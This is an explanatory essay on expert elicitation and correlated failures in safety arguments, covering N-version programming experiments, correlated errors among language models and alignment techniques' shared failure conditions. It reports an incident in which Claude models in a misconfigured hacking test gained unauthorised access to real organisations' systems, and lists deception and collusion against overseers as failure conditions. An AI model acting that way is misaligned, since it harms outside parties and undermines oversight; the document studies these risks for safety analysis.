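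Most panels nevertheless included one or two experts who passed, and the best expert's calibration score was generally at least 10,000 times the worst one's. Part of that gap could be luck, so Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts were real. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per study, to break any link between the answers and a particular person. If the differences were due to luck alone, the real panel's average calibration should exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in about 2.5 of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck could still explain all the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

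Weighting experts by their scores is more contested. Cooke and Goossens collected 45 earlier panels with 521 experts. In 27 of them, the weighted combination scored better than both equal weights and the best single expert. In 15 others, it was identical to the best expert because everyone else had a weight of zero. In a study of how radioactive material moves through soil, the four experts and every combination of them scored poorly on calibration, at about 0.0001. Re-examining the data produced no convincing explanation, and Cooke and Goossens attributed the result to the small panel and bad luck.

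Those comparisons use the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours weighting. A fairer test sets the weights on some seed questions and judges them on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 studies, using every possible split with 80% of the questions for setting the weights and 20% for testing. Weighting beat equal weights in 26 of the studies, compared with 32 when they used the same questions for both. The typical ratio of the weighted combined score to the equal-weight one fell from 3.36 to 1.44. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, weighting did worse than equal weights at every split they tried.

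Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42. But its average calibration score on the held-out questions was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly accurate forecaster would average 0.5, and these scores are hard to tell apart with only two or three test questions per set. Performance weighting won because its ranges were narrower. Narrow ranges are useful for planning, but in a safety argument it may matter more that the range contains the true value.

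Earlier tests were less favourable. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none in a later analysis of 40. Colson and Cooke object that the approach is biased against weighting. They give the example of two experts forecasting a coin toss, one of whom puts the chance of heads at 80% and the other at 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is removed, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%.

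The objection is sound, but it also shows how much one answer can change the weights. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from every set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to one. They acknowledge that this kind of test supports the method in general, not the particular weights in any one study.

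Save re-analysed 47 studies, with 548 questions, and also found little difference between equal weights and the classical model. The average gap between the probabilities a method gives and how often the events occur was about 2.8 percentage points for equal weights and 3.2 for the classical model. A new method that corrects each expert's usual errors reduced the gap to 1.8, though Save chose its settings using the same data. Save also left out one question at a time, so Colson and Cooke's objection may apply to the classical model's figure.

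The case for asking experts about their uncertainty is stronger than the case for any particular weights. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging experts' median guesses to get a single best estimate gave errors about 1.46 times as large as taking the median of their equally weighted distributions, and about 1.65 times as large as taking the median of a weighted combination. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, and the average of their medians was 533. Both combined distributions had medians close to 200.

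This assumes that people who do well on seed questions also do well on the questions that matter. Researchers can rarely check, because they consult experts when they can't observe the answer. The property study was an exception, since the firm learned the rents on its own buildings a year later. Over all 31 quantities, including the 16 seed questions, the performance-weighted answer had a calibration score of 0.82, against 0.005 for equal weights. That is encouraging, but it is only one study, its seed questions were fairly similar to the others (both concerned rents), and the performance-weighted answer came from a single expert. For experts on AI failures, accuracy would be less likely to carry over if the seed questions were about today's systems and the safety argument was about a new one.

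### Asking experts how quantities depend on each other

Calibration on separate quantities does not settle how those quantities move together. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, review the ways of asking. The most common is a conditional probability. The organiser tells the expert that Y turned out above its median and asks for the chance that X did too. An answer of 50% means the expert sees no relation of this kind between them. If the organiser also assumes that the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, then

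P(X above its median | Y above its median) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π,

so an answer of 70% implies a correlation of about 0.59.

That conversion needs care in a safety argument because two pairs of quantities can have the same overall correlation but differ greatly in how often both take extreme values together. An expert's answer about medians may therefore be of little help in estimating how often two failures happen together when each happens 1% of the time. Some researchers instead ask experts how likely an extremely bad outcome in one quantity is, given an extremely bad outcome in the other. The answer is closer to what a developer with three barriers needs to know, but experts will have seen few such cases.

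Other methods ask for a correlation outright, or describe two random draws and ask how likely it is that the one with the higher X also has the higher Y. For height and weight, this means asking how likely it is that the taller of two people is also the heavier. Human-reliability analysts often use words instead. In their Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, an expert classes the dependence of error B on error A as zero, low, medium, high or complete, and the analyst computes

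P(B | A) = (1 + K × P(B)) / (K + 1),

with K equal to 19 for low dependence, 6 for medium, 1 for high and 0 for complete. Suppose a reviewer approves 1% of harmful actions overall. For harmful actions that the filter has already passed, "low" dependence raises this to about 6%, "medium" to 15% and "high" to just over 50%. The scale at least makes experts consider dependence, but a great deal rides on the choice of one word and on the number that convention attaches to it.

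The evidence on which method works best is mixed. In an experiment described in the 2017 review, MBA students judged pairs such as height and weight, or the prices of two shares. Asking for the probability that two things are both true was the least accurate method, and asking for conditional probabilities ranked fourth out of six. Asking directly for a correlation did better, but other researchers have found that even trained statisticians struggle with it. Most of these pairs are also familiar, unlike an AI developer's filter and reviewer.

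Experts make systematic mistakes too. Werner and colleagues' 2018 guide lists several, including confusing the probability of X given Y with that of Y given X, and seeing correlations that fit an existing belief. People also tend to overestimate the probability of X given Y when they think Y causes X. Pearl's suggestion to reason from causes may therefore help people decide which arrows to draw but make them overconfident about how strong the effects are. The guide's remedies include asking for alternative scenarios and choosing experts with different backgrounds.

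For more than a few variables, organisers usually ask for a Bayesian network. The experts' work grows quickly, since a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 probabilities. A shortcut called noisy-OR needs only ten, one for each cause acting alone. It assumes that each cause that is present independently fails to produce the effect with probability 1 − pᵢ, so

P(effect) = 1 − the product, over the causes present, of (1 − pᵢ).

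A "leaky" version of the shortcut adds one more number for causes outside the model. Adam Zagorecki and Marek Druzdzel tested these shortcuts with an invented system in which three causes could make a rock float. Participants experimented with the system and then estimated the probabilities. Their estimates were most accurate with the leaky version and least accurate when they had to give every conditional probability. Participants seem to estimate better when they have fewer numbers to estimate. But the shortcut needs fewer numbers because it makes another independence assumption, so it would be a bad choice if two causes produced harm only in combination.

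### Groups that build networks

BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) is an online system that helps groups with no previous training build a Bayesian network. Erik Nyberg and colleagues describe it in a 2022 paper. Members first work on their own, choosing variables, drawing arrows between them and then adding probabilities. They can then see and discuss one another's work, while a facilitator assembles a shared network. The software calculates what the network implies and helps the group write a report. In early experiments, BARD improved people's reasoning and reports on suitable problems.

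A procedure like this addresses the right task, because the group has to say which variables matter and which arrows to leave out. But a better report is only indirect evidence that the arrows are right, since a missing arrow may not affect the answer to the group's question.

High calibration scores for quantities are indirect evidence too, because experts can know how often each of the three barriers fails and still miss a common cause. The organisers could add seed questions about joint failures. For example, they could ask how many of the harmful actions that the filter passed in the last test were also approved by the reviewer. This would help, but it would check only the dependencies that the organisers thought to ask about.

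According to the 2017 review, researchers have written more about how to elicit the arrows of a Bayesian network than its numbers. But few protocols score experts' choice of variables and arrows the way the classical model scores their ranges. The d-calibration score, which compares an expert's correlation matrix with the observed one, and a study of the river Meuse come closer to doing this. Scoring arrows requires a system whose true structure is already known, and such systems are much harder to find than ten measured quantities.

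## The view that assumed independence should not be trusted without evidence

Engineers who build aircraft controls, railway signals and reactor shutdown systems tend to be stricter about assumed independence than specialists in elicitation are. They readily ask experts which failures might be related, but when an expert judges two failures to be unrelated, they want evidence before relying on that judgment in a safety argument.

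Much of the distrust of assumed independence comes from the very low failure rates that safety-critical systems have to reach. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures of critical systems on commercial aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than about one per billion hours of operation. Nobody can test for that directly, because a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. But an engineer could test two separately written programs for a few years each and conclude that each fails about once in 30,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. That 30,000-fold improvement over a single program comes entirely from assuming independence, and nobody has observed it.

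Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently at the low failure rates life-critical software requires. Showing that two programs almost never fail together would take about as much testing as showing that one program almost never fails. They also considered the subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

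Accident records give another reason for caution. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no accident involving a modern aircraft was caused by a failure to verify the software against its safety requirements. They attribute the problem to requirements that did not cover every hazard, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the effects of a fault in a single sensor. They say guaranteed safe AI includes only three of the eight steps in the usual engineering process. Hazard analysis, which identifies what could go wrong, is not one of the three, although they allow that it may be implicit.

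### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of an independence assumption comes from software. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg. The signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Advocates expected separate teams to make different mistakes, and some argued that each version would therefore need less testing.

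Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The program checks fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. All the students worked from the same specification, which the researchers had improved after problems in an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with one another.

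Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out a shared mistake from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program. Any discrepancy counted as a failure.

Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. To work out how often independent programs would fail together, let pᵢ be the failure rate of program i. The chance that none fails on a given input is

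P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

and the chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = the sum, over all i, of P₀ × pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ).

The chance that two or more fail is therefore 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over a million inputs, this comes to about 127 coincident failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above that figure. Exactly two programs failed on 551 inputs, three on 343, and between four and eight on the other 361.

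Some pairs of programs were much worse than the total suggests. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on 936 inputs altogether, so if the two programs had failed independently, we would expect them to share about 0.3 failures.

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults and found that about half involved two or more programs. Some students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail in borderline cases with limited precision. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

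Twenty-one of the students also estimated how reliable their own programs were, giving answers from 75% to 100%. Most of these expert estimates were too low, whereas the assumption about structure was too optimistic by a factor of ten.

### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several former students attacked the experiment. They argued that the student programmers had followed no common development standard, that 200 tests were too few, and that a program of a few hundred lines left little room for diversity. They also cited their own experiment, which used a 64-page specification and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. In their view, better practice would have prevented most of the shared mistakes.

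In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong comparison, because a vote depends on whether programs fail on the same inputs. In their own data, different faults in unrelated parts of two programs had often caused failures on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence. They also argued that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which would make the versions more alike. To the criticism that their programs were of poor quality, they replied that the published failure rates from earlier UCLA experiments were far higher than those in their own experiment.

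The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. One of the critics held that a voting system fails only if most versions give the same wrong answer, whereas Knight and Leveson counted any input on which most versions fail. Which definition is right seems to depend on how the system is used. If a railway signal turns red whenever the versions disagree, different wrong answers do little harm, but an aircraft in flight may have no safe way to stop.

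Their most convincing reply is that another team had repeated the experiment. That team, which was led by Dave Eckhardt of NASA and included one of the critics, had 20 programs written at four universities by a method close to UCLA's and ran them on 921,000 inputs. The team also rejected the assumption of independence, and reported the work in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

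The critics may still be right that a stricter process reduces shared mistakes. At the time, nobody had compared processes in a controlled experiment, and students had written the programs in all of these studies. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem and that engineers should not assume it elsewhere. We cannot use their tenfold excess to estimate the excess in another system.

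### Why separate work does not produce separate failures

The programs written in Virginia and California failed on some of the same inputs even though their programmers never met. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already offered an explanation that requires only that some inputs be harder than others.

Imagine all the programs that competent people might write for a given specification. For each input, let t be the share of those programs that would fail on it. Now pick two programs at random, without letting the choice of one affect the choice of the other. On an input with difficulty t, each fails with probability t, and both fail with probability t². Averaging over the inputs that turn up in use gives

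P(one given program fails) = E[t],

P(both fail) = E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t).

The last step is the definition of variance. Multiplying the two failure rates gives (E[t])², which is too low by exactly the variance of the difficulty. A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which would be strange for almost any real task.

Suppose that t, the chance that a program fails on a given input, is 0 for 90% of inputs and 0.1 for the other 10%. Each of two programs then fails on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01% of inputs, but both fail on 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.1%, ten times as often. If one program has failed, the input must be one of those with t = 0.1, so the chance that the other fails rises from 1% to 10%.

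The correlation between the two programs' failures in this example is only about 0.09, which many people would call negligible, but the programs fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent. With a third program, the error grows to a factor of 100, because all three fail on 0.1 × 0.1³ = 0.01% of inputs, against one in a million under independence.

In a causal graph, the difficulty of the input is a common cause with an arrow to every program. The earlier example with three barriers has the same form, because a harmful action that looks like routine work is hard for the model's training, the filter and the reviewer to handle. Hiring separate teams removes the arrows between the programs but leaves this common cause in place.

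Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how difficulty varies between inputs, so they tried plausible distributions. In one, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. Taking a majority vote of five versions cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, but would cut it more than a hundred-thousandfold if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, rather than the five that would be enough under independence. Adding versions can even make the vote less reliable on some inputs, such as one that 60% of possible programs fail on.

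These results are averages over programs drawn from one population, and a particular pair may do better. Two programs that each fail sometimes but never on the same input beat independence. Engineers can also try to produce such pairs by using different methods. If the difficulty is t for programs written one way and u for programs written another way, then

P(both fail) = E[tu] = E[t] × E[u] + Cov(t, u),

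and a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the filter struggles only with disguised actions and the reviewer only with highly technical ones, the pair may fail together less often than the product suggests. This is the best case for diversity. But it requires that the hard inputs differ, and having different people or organisations build the barriers doesn't establish that they do.

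### Coding agents in place of students

Coding agents, which are AI models that write and test software, have made the experiment much easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for 69 attempts in total. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

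Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, but two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when independence predicts about 115. Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. There were 146 pairs written in different languages where both programs sometimes failed, and in 81 of them the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Pairs from different coding tools shared failures in much the same way.

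Most of the problems came from one geometric test. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains them, which can be much smaller for a long, flat triangle. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. The circle mistake seems to reflect difficulty rather than ambiguity, since the two circles are different.

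A shared specification is an obvious common cause, but Shape of Code reports no known published study of how much it contributes. Unlike the students, the agents were also trained on overlapping collections of text and code. The experiment can't separate the two causes. It also used only one problem, and each model wrote only one program in each language.

### Whether language models make the same mistakes

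Developers often use one model to check another, so it matters whether models make the same mistakes on ordinary questions as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both answered a question wrongly, it checked whether they had picked the same wrong option. On the smaller leaderboard, they had done so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models picked randomly among the wrong options. On the larger one, where most questions have nine wrong options, they had done so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected from random picking.

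Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This is a problem for a developer who wants two accurate models that make different mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each use a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interview the top quarter. If the rankings of 20 firms were independent, 0.75²⁰ of the applicants, or about 0.3%, would get no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so shared mistakes don't account for the whole gap, but assuming independence would have underestimated the share without interviews by a factor of about 60.

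The 60% figure is limited as evidence for a safety argument because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. A filter that can only pass or block an action misses a harmful one only by passing it, so two filters that both miss it always agree.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that comes closer to what is needed. In outline it is

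κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

where "by chance" means for two independent models of the same accuracy. Take a yes-or-no task on which two models are each 90% accurate. If they were independent, both would be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, then κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, and both are wrong 5.5% of the time instead of 1%. For multiple-choice questions the measure also treats different wrong answers as disagreement and takes account of the probability that each model gives to each option.

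Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and calculated κ within each group. They compared only models from different developers, so that one company's habits would not drive the result. κ tended to be higher among more accurate models. Question difficulty did not seem to explain the trend, because κ was only slightly higher on harder questions.

Goel and colleagues also tested models as judges. Nine models marked the free-text answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers, and every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy. Using a judge from another company therefore does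 not guarantee an independent check.

Both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, and Goel and colleagues point out that they found correlations but did not establish causes. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones tested, but the newer coding agents of 2026 also shared mistakes.

### Which alignment techniques may fail together

Alignment techniques are ways of training or designing an AI system so that it does not cause harm. Developers increasingly speak of using several at once, in the hope that one will hold if another fails. Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* how much this protection depends on the techniques failing independently. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together.

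Nobody has data on such failures, so Dung and Mai reason about the conditions under which each technique might fail. They consider seven:

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of the technique, for example in lost performance.
- Capability: AI systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models begin to fake good behaviour early in training.
- Collusion: AI systems work together against the people overseeing them.
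- Spread: training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in general.
- Judging: checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Transfer: good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

The table gives their verdicts, where "yes" means that the technique may fail under that condition.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spread | Judging | Transfer |
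|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (people rate the model's answers) | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback (another model rates them) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training (a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate (two models argue before a human judge) | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
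| Representation engineering (engineers alter the model's internal representations) | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI (a system that explains and predicts but does not act) | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification (a person splits hard tasks into easy ones for weaker models) | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

In Dung and Mai's analysis, every condition that threatens human feedback also threatens AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, so adding those two techniques gives no protection against the conditions under which human feedback may fail. Developers are least likely to pay for the techniques with the fewest weaknesses, Scientist AI and iterated amplification. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because most of the conditions that threaten one don't threaten the other.

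They call the analysis exploratory, and it contains some inconsistencies. They say in the discussion that iterated amplification may be open to deception and collusion, but their table lists it as open to neither. They also describe representation engineering in one place as open only to deception, but the table adds transfer. A more basic problem is that each "no" is a structural assumption by two researchers whose accuracy nobody has scored. A mistaken "yes" does less harm than a mistaken "no", just as an extra arrow in a causal graph does less harm than a missing one. The table gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a joint failure rate from it.

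At least one pair of safeguards turned out to be less distinct than their designers intended. Goel and colleagues note that researchers proposed unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Later work found that the two had much the same effect on the model's behaviour.

### A test environment that was not sealed

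Assuming independence leaves an arrow out of a causal diagram, and so does assuming that nothing a model does during a test can affect the outside world. For example, in tests of hacking ability, the model receives a fictional scenario and tries to break into a machine on a test network, which is acceptable only if the network is sealed off.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which the assumption was false. The Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

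The false assumption that the test was sealed had also weakened other protections. The models were running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released models, which is standard practice in such tests but makes sense only if the test is sealed. A model that believed its instructions also had less reason to hold back, although Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A safety argument that counted the sealed network, the safeguards and the model's own restraint as three independent barriers would have been badly wrong.

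The error also took months to find. Anthropic reported three incidents in July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January, among runs that its first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. One outside partner had built all four tests, so this is probably closer to one structural mistake than to four, and it gives little idea of how often such assumptions are false. But checking whether a test machine can reach the internet takes little effort, and it would probably have been enough to catch the error in this case.

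### How much protection is left

Defenders of multiple safeguards can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that a second safeguard can be well worth having even if failures are dependent. The figures in Knight and Leveson's reply support them. In the 1986 experiment, a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while groups of three with a majority vote failed on 0.004%, a seventeenfold improvement. With the same individual failure rates but independent failures, the groups would have failed on about 0.0001%, an improvement of more than 600 times. In the NASA experiment, voting cut the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. This thirtyfold improvement was within a factor of about two of what would be expected if failures were independent.

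The coding agents gained less from voting. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three, and the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. They regard this as strong evidence for the method, but one very bad program accounts for more than half of the failures, and without it the average for single programs would be about 173. Voting therefore helped mostly by outvoting that program. It could not correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs shared it, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

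Voting produced a threefold gain in one experiment and a thirtyfold gain in another, and nobody could have predicted either figure just from knowing that the programs were written separately. Knight and Leveson also complained that almost nobody had checked whether the money for extra versions would be better spent on testing or formal verification. That objection is weaker now that an agent can write another version cheaply, but it still applies to expensive safeguards such as human review.

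Adding a barrier in series is less risky than adding a voter. If harm requires every barrier to fail, another barrier cannot make harm more likely unless it makes people careless. The choice of barrier still matters a great deal. Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful actions and a developer can add one of two reviewers. The first approves 1% of harmful actions overall but half of those the filter misses, so both barriers fail 0.5% of the time. The second approves 5% of harmful actions whether or not the filter misses them, so both fail 0.05% of the time. The second reviewer has the worse individual record, but both barriers fail a tenth as often with it as with the first. This is why Dung and Mai would often put research money into techniques that fail under different conditions, even if they fail more often.

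## How often experts name the right variables and links

No study gives a general rate at which experts leave out variables or get causal links wrong, because researchers can seldom be sure of the true causal graph. The surest way to establish the graph is to change a variable and see which others change, but Didelez (2025) points out in *Discussion of Anne's OCIS Talk* that checking a whole graph this way means intervening on many of its variables, which is usually impossible.

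The existing evidence comes from comparing experts' judgments with measured dependence, with other experts' judgments, and with graphs that an algorithm learned from data. None of these comparisons can establish whether the experts have the structure right. Experts can estimate the correlations correctly but draw the wrong arrows, they can agree because they all overlook the same thing, and the algorithm's graph may be the one that is wrong when it differs from theirs.

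### Seven experts on the river Meuse

The fullest test against measured dependence is about floods. In *Structured Expert Elicitation of Dependence Between River Tributaries Using Nonparametric Bayesian Networks*, Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues (2025) asked seven specialists in hydrology and flood risk how strongly the flood peaks of ten tributaries of the Meuse are related. This matters because the severity of the worst floods on the main river depends on how many tributaries are high at once.

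Each expert drew a Bayesian network of the tributaries and gave every arrow a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the order of floods by size on one river matches the order on another. If several arrows pointed to a river, the expert gave each correlation as what remained once the rivers at the start of any earlier arrows were known. Software then calculated the correlation for every pair of rivers, including pairs with no arrow between them. The researchers had worried that ten rivers would be too many, but the experts finished within half an hour.

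The researchers compared each expert's correlations with those observed in flow records for 106 floods. They left out one tributary, the Sambre, because its shorter record would have reduced the number of usable floods to 46. The other nine rivers form 36 pairs, so the comparison covers 36 correlations per expert.

The d-calibration score measures how close the two matrices are. If R₁ is the observed matrix, R₂ is the expert's, and |R| is the determinant of a matrix, then

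distance = √(1 − |R₁|^(1/4) × |R₂|^(1/4) / |½R₁ + ½R₂|^(1/2)),

d-calibration score = 1 − distance.

The determinant is 1 when all the correlations are zero, and it falls towards 0 as the rivers become easier to predict from one another. An expert scores 1 only if their matrix matches the observed one exactly.

For two rivers with correlation r, the determinant is 1 − r². Suppose the observed correlation is 0.8. An expert who says 0.5 scores 0.77, and one who says the rivers are independent scores 0.61. An expert who says 0.95 scores only 0.67, even though 0.95 is closer to 0.8 than 0.5 is. Overestimating a strong correlation therefore lowers the score quite heavily, although in a safety argument that is usually the less dangerous mistake. Scores also tend to be lower with more rivers, because errors in many correlations add up. In the Meuse study, a guess that all nine rivers were independent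 would have scored 0.107.

The table shows the experts' results, along with their classical model calibration scores for estimates of flood sizes on each river.

| Expert | d-calibration score | Calibration on single quantities | Rain included in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.444 | 0.19 | no |
| F | 0.411 | 0.00000005 | no |
| D | 0.371 | 0.68 | no |
| B | 0.308 | 0.0005 | no |
| C | 0.284 | 0.00000002 | yes |
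| G | 0.268 | 0.006 | yes |
| A | 0.165 | 0.0008 | no |

All seven experts beat the threshold of 0.150 the researchers set for an uninformed guess, but only two passed the usual 5% test on single quantities. This suggests that people who are badly overconfident about how large floods get may still know which rivers flood together.

The threshold is low, however. There was no established pass mark, so Rongen and colleagues generated random networks and set the threshold at the score that only 5% of uninformed guesses would exceed. They assumed that even an uninformed guesser would know none of the correlations was negative. Without that assumption, the threshold falls to just under 0.09, and someone who declared all the rivers independent would have passed. The researchers also calculated how probable the observed floods would be under each matrix. By that measure, Experts A and C did worse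 than an assumption of complete independence.

### Whether skill with quantities carries over

Structured elicitation would be much easier to extend to structure if experts who did well on seed questions about single quantities also did well on dependence. In the Meuse study, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.21 (p = 0.64). Expert F was second best on dependence but second worst on single quantities. With only seven experts, however, the study could easily have missed a fairly strong relationship.

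An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In 2014, Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm asked experts about air pollution and, according to Rongen and colleagues, found that the two skills were generally, though not always, well correlated. Because the two results conflict, an organiser who needs to know how well experts judge dependence should test that directly.

Giving better experts more weight made little difference on the Meuse. The plain average of the seven matrices scored 0.439, almost as high as the best expert, and the average weighted by the experts' scores got 0.437. The researchers then added an imaginary eighth expert who thought all the rivers were independent. The plain average fell to 0.353 and the weighted average to 0.403. Weighting seems useful mainly as protection against an expert who is badly wrong.

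The weighting that would have worked best in hindsight relied heavily on Expert A, even though Expert A had the lowest score. Expert A overestimated the correlations, which offset the other experts' tendency to underestimate them. If experts on AI failures also tend to underestimate dependence, averaging their answers won't remove the error.

### Why a good score does not show the right arrows

An expert can get a good d-calibration score with a graph that omits a common cause, because the score compares correlations and quite different graphs can produce similar ones. Heavy rain over a region is an obvious common cause of floods on neighbouring rivers, but only Experts C and G included rain in their graphs, and they came fifth and sixth out of seven. The other five drew arrows from river to river, and four of them scored higher. Drawing the graphs this way was not a mistake, since the task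 was to get the correlations right.

The direction of an arrow had little effect on the score either. Four experts drew an arrow from the French part of the Meuse to the Semois, and three drew it the other way. Either arrow can represent the same correlation, but they would give different predictions if engineers dammed one of the rivers.

The task was also easier than the one experts face in a safety case. The organisers supplied the list of rivers, so the study did not test whether experts think of the right variables. The variables were all the same kind of physical quantity, no expert gave a negative correlation, and some of the experts work on the Meuse professionally. Rongen and colleagues recommend further tests with more varied quantities and more complex structures.

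Their model of dependence also can't represent rivers that are moderately related in ordinary floods but closely related in extreme ones, the kind of dependence that matters most for the three barriers.

### How far experts agree with one another

The seven Meuse graphs also show how much experts disagree about links (arrows regardless of direction). Of the 45 possible pairs of the ten tributaries, 20 are linked in at least one graph, but only five are linked in all seven. Expert A gave two of those five links a strength of zero, which amounts to leaving them out, so the count of five overstates the agreement.

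Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because an expert who includes rain may not need a link between two rivers that rain affects. It is fairer to compare the five experts who used only the rivers. All five drew the same eight of the 20 links but disagreed about the other 12. For each of those 12, some of the experts either added an unnecessary link or left out a necessary one.

We can roughly estimate how often experts omit links by treating a link as real if most of these five experts drew it. There are 15 such links, and 11 of the 75 individual judgments about them were omissions, or about 15%. The majority could be wrong, so this figure measures disagreement rather than error, and it excludes any link that most of the experts missed. Still, it suggests that one expert working alone will often leave out something that colleagues would have included.

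Omitted variables may be the bigger problem. *Reflection on modern methods* (Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues, 2022) describes a workshop on online consultation, which lets patients in English general practice write to their doctor through a website. The 20 participants included patients, doctors, a nurse, researchers, health service managers and people from industry. They worked in groups to draw causal graphs, and the research team separately drew its own from published studies, for questions that included how online consultation affects the use of hospital services.

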